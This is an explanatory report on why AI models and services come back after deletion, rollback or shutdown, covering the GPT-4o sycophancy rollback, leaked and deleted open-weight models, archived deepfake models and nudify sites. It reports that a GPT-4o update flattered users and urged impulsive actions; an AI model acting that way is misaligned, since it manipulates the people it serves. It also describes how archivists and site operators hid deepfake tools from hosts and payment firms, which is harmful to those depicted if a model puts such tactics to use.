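# Why removed AI capabilities resurface and what that implies for rollback plans

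## What does it mean to remove an AI capability, and in what ways can it come back?

An AI capability is something an AI model does well enough for people to use, such as writing software, finding security flaws, or turning an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. Developers, hosting sites and governments sometimes try to remove a capability that people already have. They delete files, close websites, or switch a model off, as Anthropic did with its Fable 5 model for 19 days in June 2026 under a US order. The capability has often come back, but not always. Whether it does depends in good part on what they removed and who else had it at the time.

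### Weights, training and access

Most current AI models are neural networks, which process data through layers of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. The numbers that record those strengths are the model's weights. During training, an algorithm runs a very large number of examples through the network and adjusts the weights when the network gets something wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, is a separate step in which a computer loads the weights, takes in a request and calculates an answer.

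Training, the expensive part of the work, therefore produces a set of files, and anyone with a copy can run the model without repeating the training. A laptop is enough for a small model, but the largest downloadable ones require substantial computing power and expertise, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Anyone with the files can also change how the model behaves by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data.

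The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights, and users send requests to its servers through an app or a programming interface. If a model is open-weight, anyone may download the weights. Some arrangements fall in between, such as letting customers fine-tune a model they cannot download, but the download is what matters for removal. According to Tse and colleagues, a developer who allows it gives up the ability to gate access, monitor use and roll back a release. A hosted provider can fix a fault for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a fix, which users may ignore.

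Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. A developer can open a closed model later, but open-weight models "cannot be retroactively closed", Tse and colleagues write. Their framework is joint work by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models itself. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and the company published the full weights last. Until that final stage, Z.AI could presumably have switched the model off for everyone.

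Licence terms do not restore control over released weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade. Theft or a leak could also put a hosted model's weights into circulation, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025.

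### Four things somebody can remove

People use "removal" to mean removing one copy of a model, a service built on the model, one of the model's features or behaviours, or everyone's access to the capability from any source. Removing one of these does not necessarily remove the others. In a hypothetical case, a developer publishes an open-weight image model, and someone else uses it to build a website that undresses people in photographs.

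If a hosting site deletes the model file, the website keeps running because its operator has a copy. If the police shut down the website, the model is still on the hosting site and on an unknown number of private disks. If the developer releases a new version that refuses to draw nudes, only that version loses the behaviour, and the website's operator has no reason to update. Even if every copy of the model vanished, another developer's model might do the same job.

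Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, but copies that people have stored or re-uploaded survive, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". Training a model on human feedback doesn't directly remove its ability to produce dangerous outputs either, but steers it away from them, according to *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an incident-response plan for AI developers.

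A capability can be more or less available, depending on how many people can get it and how much money and effort that takes. A removal that leaves copies behind can therefore still do some good. Bengio and colleagues regard deletion by a host as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though not to motivated ones. Even deleting every copy of a model can change almost nothing if people can easily get the same capability elsewhere. Tse and colleagues argue that openly releasing a model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. The same reasoning suggests that deleting such a model removes little risk.

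### Takedown, withdrawal, recall, rollback, pause

Plans for dealing with dangerous models use several words for removal, and the differences matter.

| Term | What someone does | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Takedown | Removes a file, site, app or bot from the place where people reached it | Copies elsewhere, including the operator's own |
| Withdrawal | Stops offering a model to new or existing users | The provider's weights, and any copies users downloaded |
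| Recall | Ends the use of a model that users already have or rely on | Copies that nobody can trace |
| Rollback | Returns to an earlier state | Whatever the earlier state already contained |
| Pause | Halts training or release for a set time or until a condition is met | Everything already released |

The EU's AI Act defines both "recall" and "withdrawal." According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a recall is any measure that aims to get an AI system back from deployers (people and organizations that use it for non-private purposes), take it out of service, or make it unusable once they have it. A withdrawal aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market.

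The Act's definitions of recall and withdrawal fit hosted services better than files, because someone who returns a file may well keep a copy. Both definitions depend on what a measure aims to do, so a measure can count as a recall even if half the copies stay in use. Both also apply to AI "systems", meaning a model together with the parts that make it a product. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The Act defines the general-purpose model itself separately. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows that amendments in 2026 changed other parts of the article but not the definitions of recall and withdrawal.

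"Rollback" has two senses that are easy to confuse. One is a provider putting its previous model back into service, which is fairly routine engineering. The other is returning the whole world to a lower level of capability, which would require every provider and everyone who holds the weights to cooperate or be forced to.

Even a single provider can restrict a model without switching it off. O'Brien and colleagues list blocking particular users, capping the number of requests, disabling features and forbidding certain uses. Shutdown can mean taking the model off the market, cutting power to the machines that run it, or destroying it. It can also mean keeping the model offline until an independent review approves its return. They were writing about hosted models, and they concede that the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for open-source ones.

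### Three routes of return

A removed capability returns most directly when the same files appear at another address, known as a mirror, which requires only one surviving copy. Unaltered files are easy to identify because their checksum (a short code calculated from a file's contents) matches the original's. Fine-tuning or compressing a model changes the checksum, but the result still counts as a copy because it could not exist unless someone had kept the weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on Hugging Face, similarly treats a model as derived from another if it inherits that model's weights, but not if it merely shares the architecture or code.

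Labels don't help much in applying that test, because more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parentage, according to earlier work cited in *modelDNA* (2026). That paper describes a tool that traces descent by comparing samples of models' weights. At least ten papers since 2024 have found traces of descent that survive fine-tuning, merging with other models or compression, so a modified copy may still be detectable. But the comparison requires access to the weights, which an investigator doesn't have when a website keeps its model on its own servers.

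Users may instead move to a substitute, a different model or service that was already available and does the job well enough. Nobody has restored anything in that case, so the evidence has to come from dates and usage: the substitute was available before the removal, and its use rose afterwards by roughly as much as use of the withdrawn service fell. The existence of an alternative does not show that people moved to it, since some may have given up, and a rise in its use is not conclusive if it was already growing. For users of a leading hosted model, an open-weight substitute may be somewhat worse, but probably not by much. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

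Rebuilding is usually the slowest route. Someone produces the capability again without the old weights, by training a new model or fine-tuning a different one. The signs are a training date after the removal and weights not derived from the removed model. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, makes the origin harder to trace. The new model need not inherit any weights from the old one, so comparing weights would probably reveal no connection, even though its makers relied on the removed model's outputs, which they may have saved while it was still online. Training records would show whether the new model was trained on those outputs. Without them, an investigator might have only a suspicious similarity between the two models' answers.

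A site's name doesn't prove how a removed capability came back. The site may have reopened under its old brand with a different model, or the old model may be running on a site with a new brand.

### A rollback that worked: GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's reversal of a ChatGPT update is one of the simplest examples of a successful removal. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered its users, and the company admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

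OpenAI initially said that several changes had combined badly. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. No test in the release process tracked flattery specifically. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

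Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider adds to every conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began returning all traffic to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025), citing a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that free users got the old version back first and that paying users were due to follow later on 29 April.

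This was possible because OpenAI controlled every copy of the update. Users could reach the model only through OpenAI's servers, so changing what ran there changed it for all of them. OpenAI had also kept a working earlier version that had less of the fault. Those two conditions won't always hold. O'Brien and colleagues allow for cases where a developer has to pull previous versions too, because going back one version might not solve the problem. It probably also helped that the update was only days old. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its Galactica model after three days, and O'Brien and colleagues observe that neither had significant downstream dependencies yet. They worry that companies will be less willing to act once many other products rely on a model.

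The episode is weak evidence about harder cases. OpenAI made the change voluntarily, and no outsider is known to have had the weights, so there were no known copies to redistribute. The company's own trial suggests there may have been some demand for the flattering version, but its users mostly lost a manner of speaking, and the older GPT-4o could do much the same work. The rollback also did not eliminate flattery from AI. Fortune (2025) reported experts' view that the problem was industry-wide and had no easy fix, and OpenAI was still testing further fixes after the rollback.

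## What happened when developers and hosts deleted model files?

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o because nobody outside the company is known to have had the files. When a developer deletes an open-weight model, or a restricted one that has leaked, other people usually still have copies.

### LLaMA and WizardLM 2

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights, to researchers who asked for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a link to all the model files appeared on the forum 4chan. Presumably someone with approved access had leaked them. The link used BitTorrent, which lets downloaders share pieces of a file with one another, so there was no central server from which Meta could have had the files deleted. Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face too,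 and Meta sent takedown requests.

One of those requests, Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), went to GitHub on 20 March, less than three weeks after the leak. GitHub applied it to 403 repositories, made up of one project and other users' copies of it. The number gives some idea of how fast people were copying, though these were probably not 403 sets of weights, since GitHub is built for code and limits file sizes. The takedowns did not restore Meta's control of the model. In June, two US senators complained to Meta's chief executive that LLaMA was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight", according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office.

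WizardLM 2, a language model that Microsoft researchers released openly in 2024, was public for only a few hours, whereas LLaMA had been under restricted release for at least a week before it leaked. Microsoft deleted WizardLM 2 because the team had missed a required test for toxicity, meaning abusive or offensive output. By then several people had downloaded the model, and they re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The news site concluded that nobody could now effectively remove it from the internet. That is probably right, but the case doesn't show that the copies did any harm. Because Microsoft deleted the model over a missing test rather than a known fault, people who wanted it may have seen little reason to respect the deletion.

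### VibeVoice and Mage-Flow

Microsoft had a more specific complaint about how people used VibeVoice-TTS, which turns a script into up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four speakers. The company released it on 25 August 2025 and published the 7 billion weights of a larger version the next day. On 4 September it deleted the larger version from Hugging Face and the whole project from GitHub. The project page returned a day later without the speech code. In the log on that page, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the company says it found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". It doesn't describe those uses, though it warns about impersonation, fraud and disinformation on the same page.

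The larger VibeVoice model had been public for nine days when Microsoft deleted it. That same day, the maintainer of an unofficial backup, also called *VibeVoice* (2025), posted a copy of the code from about two days earlier and put the weights back on Hugging Face. Two days later, the maintainer was promising unofficial fine-tuning code.

The backup also preserves an earlier version of Microsoft's statement, in which the company said it had disabled the project "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Microsoft could not meet that condition for weights already on other people's disks. In its current log, Microsoft says only that it removed the code.

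Volunteers have since done some of the maintenance a developer would normally do. *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)* adapts the deleted model to a widely used software library, and *VibeVoice 7B GGUF for audio.cpp* repackages it in a compressed form that needed about 13 gigabytes of memory on a high-end consumer graphics card. The volunteers could do this openly because Microsoft had released the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it. According to another mirror, *vibevoice-models*, the licence still applies to the released weights.

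Microsoft's removal was also partial. The official Hugging Face page for its smaller speech model, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, stayed up, and the company released more VibeVoice models in December 2025 and January 2026.

Something similar happened with Mage-Flow, a Microsoft model that generates and edits images. Microsoft released it on 22 July 2026, again under the MIT licence, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026). The company later took down the official Hugging Face pages. *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, from the aggregator Daily News, gave no reason but reported that versions converted by other users were still online. A user called M-vdBerg re-uploaded a copy, described in their own *Mage-Flow* as unaltered and downloaded around 30 July, and offered to delete it if a rights holder asked.

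M-vdBerg published checksums for the files, but with the official page gone, these prove little unless an outsider has a separately saved original to compare them with. The field for Microsoft's version number still contains placeholder text. Comfy-Org, which makes image-generation software, also hosts a repackaged set of the files on its *Mage-Flow* page. It seems clear that the files are available again, but it is hard to judge whether this matters for safety without knowing why Microsoft deleted them.

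### From Civitai to Hugging Face

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, deleted tens of thousands of files that its users had made, whereas Meta and Microsoft were trying to remove models they had built. Most files on Civitai are adapters, small add-ons that steer a larger image model towards a particular style, character or person. The most common kind is called a LoRA. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) counted 221,304 adapters on the site in January 2025 and found that about 15% of them imitated particular individuals.

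In May 2025, Civitai announced a ban on models of real people under pressure from payment processors, which did not want to be associated with sexual images of real people made without consent. It promised uploaders a short period before it removed the files. Users had begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord earlier that month, when Civitai hinted at policy changes, and they worked faster after the announcement. Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, or up to a tenth of the total.

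The archivists stored the files on Hugging Face under names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so a search there for a celebrity's name would find nothing. They indexed the files on a separate website, where a visitor could enter a model's old name, its old Civitai address or its SHA256 hash (a type of checksum) and get a page with sample images and links to the mirrors. Some users had also shared a program that copied models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches. The Discord channel had hundreds of members, but only a few Hugging Face accounts appear to have uploaded much of the material.

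404 Media found the copies by entering data from a list of deleted models that Wagner and Cetinic had supplied. The figure of 5,000 therefore includes only copies that a reporter could trace on one host, not private copies or any stored elsewhere. Some of the models may have had harmless uses, such as two that imitated Vladimir Putin, but the vast majority depicted female celebrities.

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. Its content policy banned sexual content created without consent but did not explicitly forbid models of real people. *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reported that the models were still up more than a week later. Transformer also found a model built to make sexual images of an actress with a teenage-looking likeness. That model had been on Hugging Face for almost five months, which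 means someone uploaded it before Civitai's ban, so the archive was not the only source of such models on the site.

Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of all the models it had reviewed. By 24 July 2025, Hugging Face had removed only some of them and had not banned the most prolific uploaders. A brief further check turned up many more models from the same accounts.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem that copies are impossible to remove. Wagner and Cetinic's list gave the hash of every deleted model, so Hugging Face could probably have searched for all the unaltered copies at once. It could also have looked through the few accounts responsible for much of the archive. Instead it responded to individual web addresses, which left journalists to search for the copies.

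Hash matching would miss any files that uploaders had altered. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) proposes a way to judge, without generating any pictures, whether someone has fine-tuned an image model on child sexual abuse images. A host could use such a test to screen uploads without committing a crime.

### GEITje, a deletion under legal pressure

The removal of GEITje came closer to working. Edwin Rijgersberg, a Dutch engineer, built the model as a hobby by training Mistral 7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, on another 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Dutch text. Much of that text came from Gigacorpus, a collection that included tens of thousands of books from the pirate library LibGen. BREIN, a Dutch anti-piracy group, forced Gigacorpus offline in the summer of 2024. Digital Watch's *Dutch copyright group shuts down AI training dataset* reported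 that BREIN's director said at the time it was hard to tell whether, and how much, AI companies had used the collection. Removing the collection didn't affect models already trained on it, so BREIN went after GEITje separately.

Rijgersberg complied in late January 2025. According to a notice on *GEITje-7B-chat*, he deleted all the weights, including intermediate versions saved during training. TorrentFreak's *LLM Taken Down Following Legal Pressure from Anti-Piracy Group* (2025) reports that he thought the law was less clear-cut than rights holders claimed, but told readers he could not afford a long court case. About a week later, the creator of a second Dutch model withdrew it rather than face a lawsuit, after BREIN asked about the training data.

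Copies of GEITje survived its deletion. Before the deletion, Rijgersberg's model page, *GEITje-7B*, listed 12 fine-tuned versions, four compressed ones and 890 downloads in a month. At least one compressed copy of a chat version, tensorblock's *GEITje-7B-chat-v2-GGUF*, stayed on Hugging Face afterward, with six downloads in the latest month shown. The two download figures are for different versions, so they don't measure how much use fell, but they suggest that few people sought out this copy.

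GEITje stayed in use mainly through GEITje 7B Ultra, a conversational version by Bram Vanroy that BREIN's action against Rijgersberg had not removed. It had about 1,300 downloads a month before the takedown. The OSAI Index (2025), a European catalogue of open models, still listed it as available that November. Researchers were still testing it in August 2026, about 19 months after Rijgersberg deleted the original. In *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of models for use by the Dutch government, it averaged 45.8 on a measure of how well a model simplifies text, against 39.7 for a version of the plain Mistral 7B.

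Weak demand, as well as the threat of a lawsuit, probably contributed to BREIN's success. TorrentFreak pointed out that many other Dutch language models were available by then, so most users had little reason to look for a copy of this one.

### LAION-5B, a dataset that came back cleaned

Deleting training data raises the same problem as deleting a model. LAION-5B is a list of links to more than five billion captioned images, published by the German non-profit LAION. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in it, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. Outside checks confirmed about a third. LAION took the dataset offline for a safety review (LAION, 2023). It also asked people to stop using the old version and delete their copies, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*.

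LAION re-released the dataset in August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries. LAION and its partners, which included two child-protection organisations, had removed 2,236 links by matching the dataset against lists of known illegal material. Many of those links were probably already dead, so LAION treats 2,236 as an upper limit on the number that still worked. Anyone with an old copy can remove the same entries by comparing it with the new list.

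A cleaned replacement gives users a reason to switch that deletion alone does not. Some have switched. For example, *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) builds a new training set on the cleaned version. But nobody seems to have counted how many holders of the old list deleted or cleaned it.

The cleaning also could not change models that companies had already trained. The makers of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025). The same paper notes that LAION-5B overlaps substantially with another public dataset, CommonPool, because both draw on the same archive of web pages. Older derivatives also remain popular. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) describes LAION-Aesthetics, a selection of attractive images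 from LAION's data, as widely used for training, though some users may have cleaned their copies.

Earlier withdrawals of image datasets provide better evidence on continued use. Peng and colleagues examined DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M and Tiny Images after their creators had withdrawn them. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), summarising that study, reports that the datasets were still available on file-sharing sites and in derived versions, and that published papers had used them hundreds of times in the months after withdrawal. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), citing the same study, names only DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M as still widely available. Some of the people still using the datasets were researchers who did so openly, in peer-reviewed publications.

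### Why a short exposure is enough

A simple calculation helps to explain why a few hours or days can be too long. Suppose N people download a model before its developer deletes it, and each later re-uploads it with probability p. One person refrains with probability 1 − p, and all of them refrain with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance that at least one copy returns is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If p is 0.1%, so that one downloader in a thousand would bother, the chance that at least one does is 63% with 1,000 downloaders and 99% with 5,000. GEITje-7B's 890 downloads in one month would give a 59% chance, if each came from a different person.

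This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured p for any of these models and download counts include repeat and automated downloads. The formula also assumes that people decide independently of one another.

In practice, people's decisions to re-upload often share a cause, which can greatly change the chance that a copy returns. Suppose a legal threat has a 50% chance of deterring everyone, and that if it fails, each person re-uploads with probability 0.2%. The average probability is still 0.1%, but with 5,000 downloaders the chance that a copy returns is now only about 50%. A threat like BREIN's may work partly by changing everyone's mind at once. Civitai's archivists instead raised p, each person's chance of re-uploading, by recruiting helpers and sharing upload software.

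Some people copy models before they are deleted. A volunteer account on Hugging Face called *backups* lists 15 models, including part of VibeVoice and DeepSeek-R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model with 685 billion parameters. If archivists routinely copy new releases, a developer that deletes a model within hours of releasing it may already be too late to stop it from circulating.

### What deletion still achieves

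The calculation covers only whether a public copy exists somewhere, not how many people find and use it. Deletion may do more to reduce that number.

Deleting a model's files can make it harder to find, but mostly when the people re-uploading it have a reason to hide it. Someone looking for a banned Civitai model had to know that the separate index existed. The VibeVoice and Mage-Flow mirrors use the models' own names because the licence allows it, so an ordinary search may find them.

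Deletion also ends official updates and support. M-vdBerg repeats Microsoft's warning that Mage-Flow is for research only, and adds that the mirror comes with no safety review or help with how the model behaves. The volunteer versions of VibeVoice suggest that this loss may be temporary for a popular model. Deletion can also backfire because people using a mirror are less likely to hear about any fault the developer later finds.

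Losing free hosting probably matters more for large models. The compressed copies of GEITje take up between 2.7 and 7.7 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-R1-0528 would need about 685 gigabytes, and someone would have to pay to serve that to thousands of people. Whoever runs the *backups* account has posted a plea for Hugging Face not to delete it, arguing that its files should not use extra storage. BitTorrent can share the cost among downloaders, as it did for LLaMA, but only while enough of them stay connected.

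The effect on casual users is the hardest to measure. Bengio and colleagues expect deletion by a host to stop many of them, but no study of the cases above seems to have compared total use before and after. That would require counting downloads of the original and every copy, but Hugging Face shows no download count for M-vdBerg's mirror, and BitTorrent has no central counter. Downloads are also an imprecise measure of use, because one download can serve a single hobbyist or a website with many visitors.

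The famous cases may also be unrepresentative, because a deleted model makes news when it comes back. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) followed 52,227 model repositories and found that 95 of them, or 0.2%, had become inaccessible by the end of the study. Their owners may have deleted some and renamed others. The researchers were studying how developers label model versions and did not check whether any of the 95 had reappeared elsewhere.

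## What happened when deepfake sites, nudify apps and criminal chatbots were shut down?

Deleting a model file leaves copies on other people's disks, but a website or chatbot also needs an address, a server, a way for people to find it and often a way to charge them. The companies that supply these can stop supplying them. Several services that made or shared deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people) have gone offline this way, and at least one large site appears to have closed for good, but their users have usually been able to go elsewhere.

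### From Reddit to MrDeepFakes

In late 2017, journalists reported on r/deepfakes, a Reddit forum whose members used AI to put celebrities' faces on the bodies of pornographic performers. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) puts the forum's membership at more than 90,000. Reddit banned the forum in February 2018 under public pressure. A week later MrDeepFakes, a website for the same material, went online, and many members moved there.

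The new site outgrew the forum. It hosted videos, taught newcomers how to make them and let people commission deepfakes from one another. The GitHub page of DeepFaceLab, a popular face-swapping program, directed users to the site for technical help. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024) found that the site did little to enforce its own rules, such as the one limiting targets to well-established celebrities. The site had over 650,000 users when it closed.

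On 5 May 2025, after seven years online, MrDeepFakes replaced its pages with a notice that it had closed because a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. According to the notice, quoted in 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*, the site had lost data and would not relaunch, and anyone claiming to have relaunched it was a fake. The provider's identity is not public.

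A site that loses its host can usually rent another server, so the lost data may have mattered more than the lost provider. The people behind the site were also losing their anonymity. CBC News and the investigative outlet Bellingcat both published investigations that year naming a man they linked to it. Reddit's ban had been much milder, because members lost a meeting place but kept their software and videos and faced no obvious legal risk.

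The legal risk was changing too. On 28 April 2025, a week before the site closed, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a report. The timing suggests that the vote prompted the provider to act, but nobody has confirmed this.

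### Did deepfake activity fall?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, counted weekly posts on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. Website A, which they leave unnamed to avoid sending it visitors, is a pornography forum with about 2.7 million registered users and a section for AI fakes. Website B, also unnamed, is an image-sharing site where users categorize their own posts. On 4chan, an anonymous message board, they studied the section for adult requests. They read the text of 1,000 opening posts there and judged 86.1% to be requests for fake sexual images, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, coworkers and classmates.

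The House vote and the closure of MrDeepFakes came a week apart, so the researchers treated them as one event beginning on 28 April. They used a method called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the event. Comparing posts before and after that date would not have been enough, because activity on a site rises and falls for many other reasons.

The method looks for a mix of the same site's other pornography sections that closely followed the deepfake section before the event. The mix might be 40% of one section, 35% of another and 25% of a third. After the event, the mix stands in for the deepfake section as it would otherwise have been. If $Y_t$ is the number of posts in the deepfake section in week $t$, and $X_{jt}$ is the number in ordinary section $j$, the estimated effect in that week is

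$$Y_t-\sum_j w_j X_{jt}$$

where the weights $w_j$ are never negative and add up to 1.

To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as if the event had affected that section instead. For every section, they divided the error of the mix after the event by its error before. If the deepfake section has the highest ratio among $N$ sections, its p-value is $1/N$, the lowest the test can give. Their results for the 23 weeks after the vote were as follows.

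| Site and section | What they counted | Average weekly gap | p-value | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, AI fakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website A, AI fakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 0.535 | 0.023 |
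| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 0.167 | 0.021 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Some of these gaps are large. Website A's extra posts equal about half of the section's average weekly total over the whole period, compared with about a third for 4chan and a little over a tenth for Website B's AI category.

The other two categories on Website B showed no significant change. Posts labelled "Celebrities" fell, but not unusually compared with the site's other sections. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also warn that users choose the labels, so they may have stopped tagging fakes as "Celebrities" or "Fakes" without posting any fewer of them.

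The 4chan result has a weak p-value because the comparison included only ten boards. The requests board changed more than the other nine, which would happen one time in ten by chance. 4chan was also offline from 14 to 25 April, so the event came just as every board was recovering. The requests board was below its synthetic control before the outage and overtook it soon afterwards, but the outage makes it harder to say why.

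Website A's growth is the hardest to explain as people simply moving from a closed site to an open one. Its deepfake section began to diverge from the control in mid-March, when MrDeepFakes was still running. The researchers suggest that users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to Britain's Online Safety Act, which had a compliance deadline on 16 March. When they moved the start of the event to that date, the average gap hardly changed, at 763 posts and 103 contributors, but the break from the earlier trend became much sharper. On Website B, posts in the AI category dipped until mid-June and only then rose steeply, which is rather late for people replacing a site that had closed on 5 May.

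The researchers conclude that pressure mostly displaced activity rather than reducing it. The evidence seems good that deepfake activity on these three sites did not fall overall, but it is weaker on where the growth came from. Over its lifetime, MrDeepFakes had 1,880 contributors who posted media, with 48,734 posts between them. Website A's weekly gaps add up to roughly 17,000 extra posts and 2,500 extra newly active contributors in 23 weeks. "Newly active" means only that someone had not posted for two months, so the same person can count more than once. Even so, former MrDeepFakes contributors probably cannot account for most of the increase, although some of the site's far more numerous viewers may have started posting.

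Something else may have increased the supply of AI fakes at the same time. The synthetic control consists of ordinary pornography, so it would not account for the effect of a better image generator or of Civitai's ban on models of real people, also in May 2025. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro say their design cannot separate the effects of the vote, the closure and the British law. The study also lacks weekly figures for MrDeepFakes itself, which are needed to compare its losses with the other sites' gains.

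The study period also ended about eight months before the Act's 48-hour removal duty took effect, and the researchers saw no sign of takedowns on any of the three sites. They therefore measured how people reacted to a law that almost nobody was yet enforcing against them. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) reports that daily activity on the 4chan board nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026, and that the board shut down in May 2026. Nobody seems to have counted where its users went.

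### DeepNude and its successors

MrDeepFakes mostly spread images that its users had made elsewhere, whereas a nudify service turns an uploaded photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude.

DeepNude, a desktop program from 2019, was an early nudify app. Ding and colleagues report that it had more than 95,000 active users and worked only on women, because its developers had trained it only on pictures of women. The developers withdrew it in June 2019, within days of press coverage, but customers already had the program. People were soon sharing copies and modified versions, including on GitHub, which deleted several. In 2020 Sensity, a company that tracked deepfakes, described a Telegram bot that ran an open-source version of DeepNude. The bot's users had publicly shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women.

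DeepNude therefore came back as a copy that was more convenient, because people using the bot didn't have to install anything or own a fast graphics card. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, counted at least 36 nudify bots on Telegram. Many take payment only in Telegram's own currency or through other in-app methods. Users can buy the currency through Apple's and Google's app stores, so the bots' operators never have to handle card payments.

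Most of the business now seems to be on websites. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) traced Clothoff, one of the best-known sites, to a loose network of similar ones. The network disguised what it sold so that payment and online service companies that banned such material would keep serving it. G2A, an online marketplace, suspended the sellers involved after Bellingcat contacted it. Indicator (2025), a publication about digital deception, reported that Clothoff's main address nevertheless had 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average between December 2024 and May 2025. Ten of the leading nudify sites together had more than 10 million visits that month, 4% more than six months earlier.

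For an earlier Indicator article, *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Mantzarlis (2025) and the researcher Santiago Lakatos examined 85 nudify sites and estimated that the business might be worth up to $36 million a year. Some sites had closed under pressure from platforms, lawsuits and regulators, but the trade as a whole had adapted.

Visitor figures rule out a collapse in the trade, but they don't give a reliable growth rate. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, found 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers in a single month of 2023. ISD found 40 million a month for 181 sites between December 2025 and March 2026 and concluded that the market had grown. But ISD's list has five times as many sites and includes face-swapping and general editing tools that lack safeguards. Someone who visits three sites is probably also counted three times.

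Closing a single site does so little partly because the same people often run several. ISD examined 28 of the busier sites and found at least 12 groups of addresses that shared an icon, a sign of common ownership. It thinks operators keep spare sites partly in case of takedowns. One of the busiest services had company registrations in both England and Belize, and its terms of service named Estonian law.

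The models are presumably not hard to replace. ISD reports that nudify tools typically use open-weight image models such as Stable Diffusion or Flux. Ding and colleagues are more cautious, because the sites rarely disclose what they run and no study has established which models each service uses. If ISD is right, a closed service can reopen with the same model without the model developer's permission.

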